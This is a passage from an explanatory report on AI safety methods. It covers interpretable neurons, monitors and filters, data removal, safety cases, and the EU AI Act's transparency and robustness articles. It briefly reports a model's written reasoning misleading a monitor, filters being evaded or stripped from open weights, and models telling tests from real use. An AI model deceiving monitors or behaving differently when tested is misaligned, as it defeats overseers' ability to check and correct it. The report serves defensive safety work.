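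Readable neurons can help prevent accidents if people can use them to find and fix faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Because neurons need no labels or extra training, they may be most useful when nobody knows in advance which fault to look for.

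### When the guarded system is very capable

Bloomfield and Rushby's advice works best when a simple guard can recognise a dangerous output. It is easy to check whether an aircraft is flying too fast, but much harder to check whether ten thousand lines of code from an AI agent contain a deliberate flaw. A learned guard can also be fooled, as when Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one monitor.

Barez and colleagues make a similar objection to filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Simple filters use few resources but are easy to evade, while better ones use more and slow the system down. Neither kind changes the model, so a highly capable model can do severe harm once someone gets past the filter. If the developer has published the model's weights, users can remove the filter.

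Developers can instead try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. The survey describes work by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still resisted attempts to teach them this material after 10,000 further training steps. However, an agent with internet access could look up some of the missing information. Developers also cannot remove every ability that might cause an accident, because many are useful.

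In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for two lines of defence. The first aims to make the model trustworthy through better human oversight during training and training on difficult cases. The second limits the damage if that fails, through monitoring and restricted access. They intend interpretability to strengthen both, for instance by checking what a model has learned or by giving a monitor access to its activations. Shah and colleagues deal mainly with misuse and with models that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. They set aside ordinary mistakes, in which a model causes harm unknowingly, because they expect standard safety engineering to reduce these effectively.

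On that division, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach would handle a model that misreads a slide, and looking inside the model matters more as systems become able to recognise and evade their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good test results before release are less reassuring than they used to be. It too recommends several layers of protection. Both camps support using layers but disagree about whether the outer ones can hold if nobody understands the model inside them.

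### Using both kinds of evidence in a safety case

Engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries write safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Bloomfield and Rushby want the writers of a safety case to search for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false.

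Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort tissue slides so that pathologists see the likely tumours first. The overall claim is that sorting will not cause more patients to suffer from late diagnosis. An outline might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified how sorting could cause harm | A review with pathologists and laboratory staff | Nobody considered what happens when staff run out of time |
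| The model rarely misses tumours at this hospital | No misses on 3,000 tumour slides from its own laboratory | The laboratory buys a new scanner |
| The model does not depend on staining or scanner marks | Its answers stay the same when researchers alter these features | It relies on some other feature that nobody thought to alter |
| Unfamiliar slides go to the front of the queue | A trial with slides from other scanners | The detector does not recognise some of them as unfamiliar |
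| A pathologist reads every slide within two days | Laboratory records | Pathologists read slides near the end of the queue less carefully |

The robustness evidence for the second claim puts an upper bound of about one in a thousand on the miss rate, by the 3/n rule, as long as conditions stay the same. Interpretability supports the third claim, which gives a reason to expect the second to remain true after small changes in the laboratory. Interpretability cannot replace the test, because a model that ignores scanner marks may still be bad at finding tumours.

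The last claim matters most here. If pathologists read every slide carefully within two days, the hospital can tolerate some doubt about the model. An agent that works for hours without supervision has no equivalent check, so its safety case would depend more on claims about the model, for which the evidence is weaker.

Barez and colleagues suggest that a developer who has looked for signs of deception should state which parts of the model the search covered, for example the 10% of connections that contributed most to the output, and should not claim that the model contains no deception.

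### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets transparency and robustness rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including software used to select job applicants, judge creditworthiness or decide which emergency patients to treat first.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its limits, the accuracy and robustness found in testing, and the circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that help to explain an output. The article does not require that anyone be able to read the model or know why it gives its answers. A provider could therefore comply by documenting an opaque network well, but such documentation would not have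 revealed the asthma rule unless someone had already found it.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself and its surroundings, and the article mentions redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs become new training data. Providers must also take appropriate measures against attacks, including tampering with training data and adversarial examples. This idea of robustness is broader than what most laboratory tests measure and closer to what safety engineers recommend.

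Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as lifts and toys, that other EU safety laws cover. The articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft because those fall under their own approval rules.

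The Act sets no minimum score for robustness and no test of whether an output is interpretable. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers that follow harmonised standards will be legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing these standards, and the delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the later dates.

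The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods, including proofs like those from Reluplex, to assess the robustness of neural networks. It does not set a pass mark, and the assessor has to choose which changes to the input the proof should cover.
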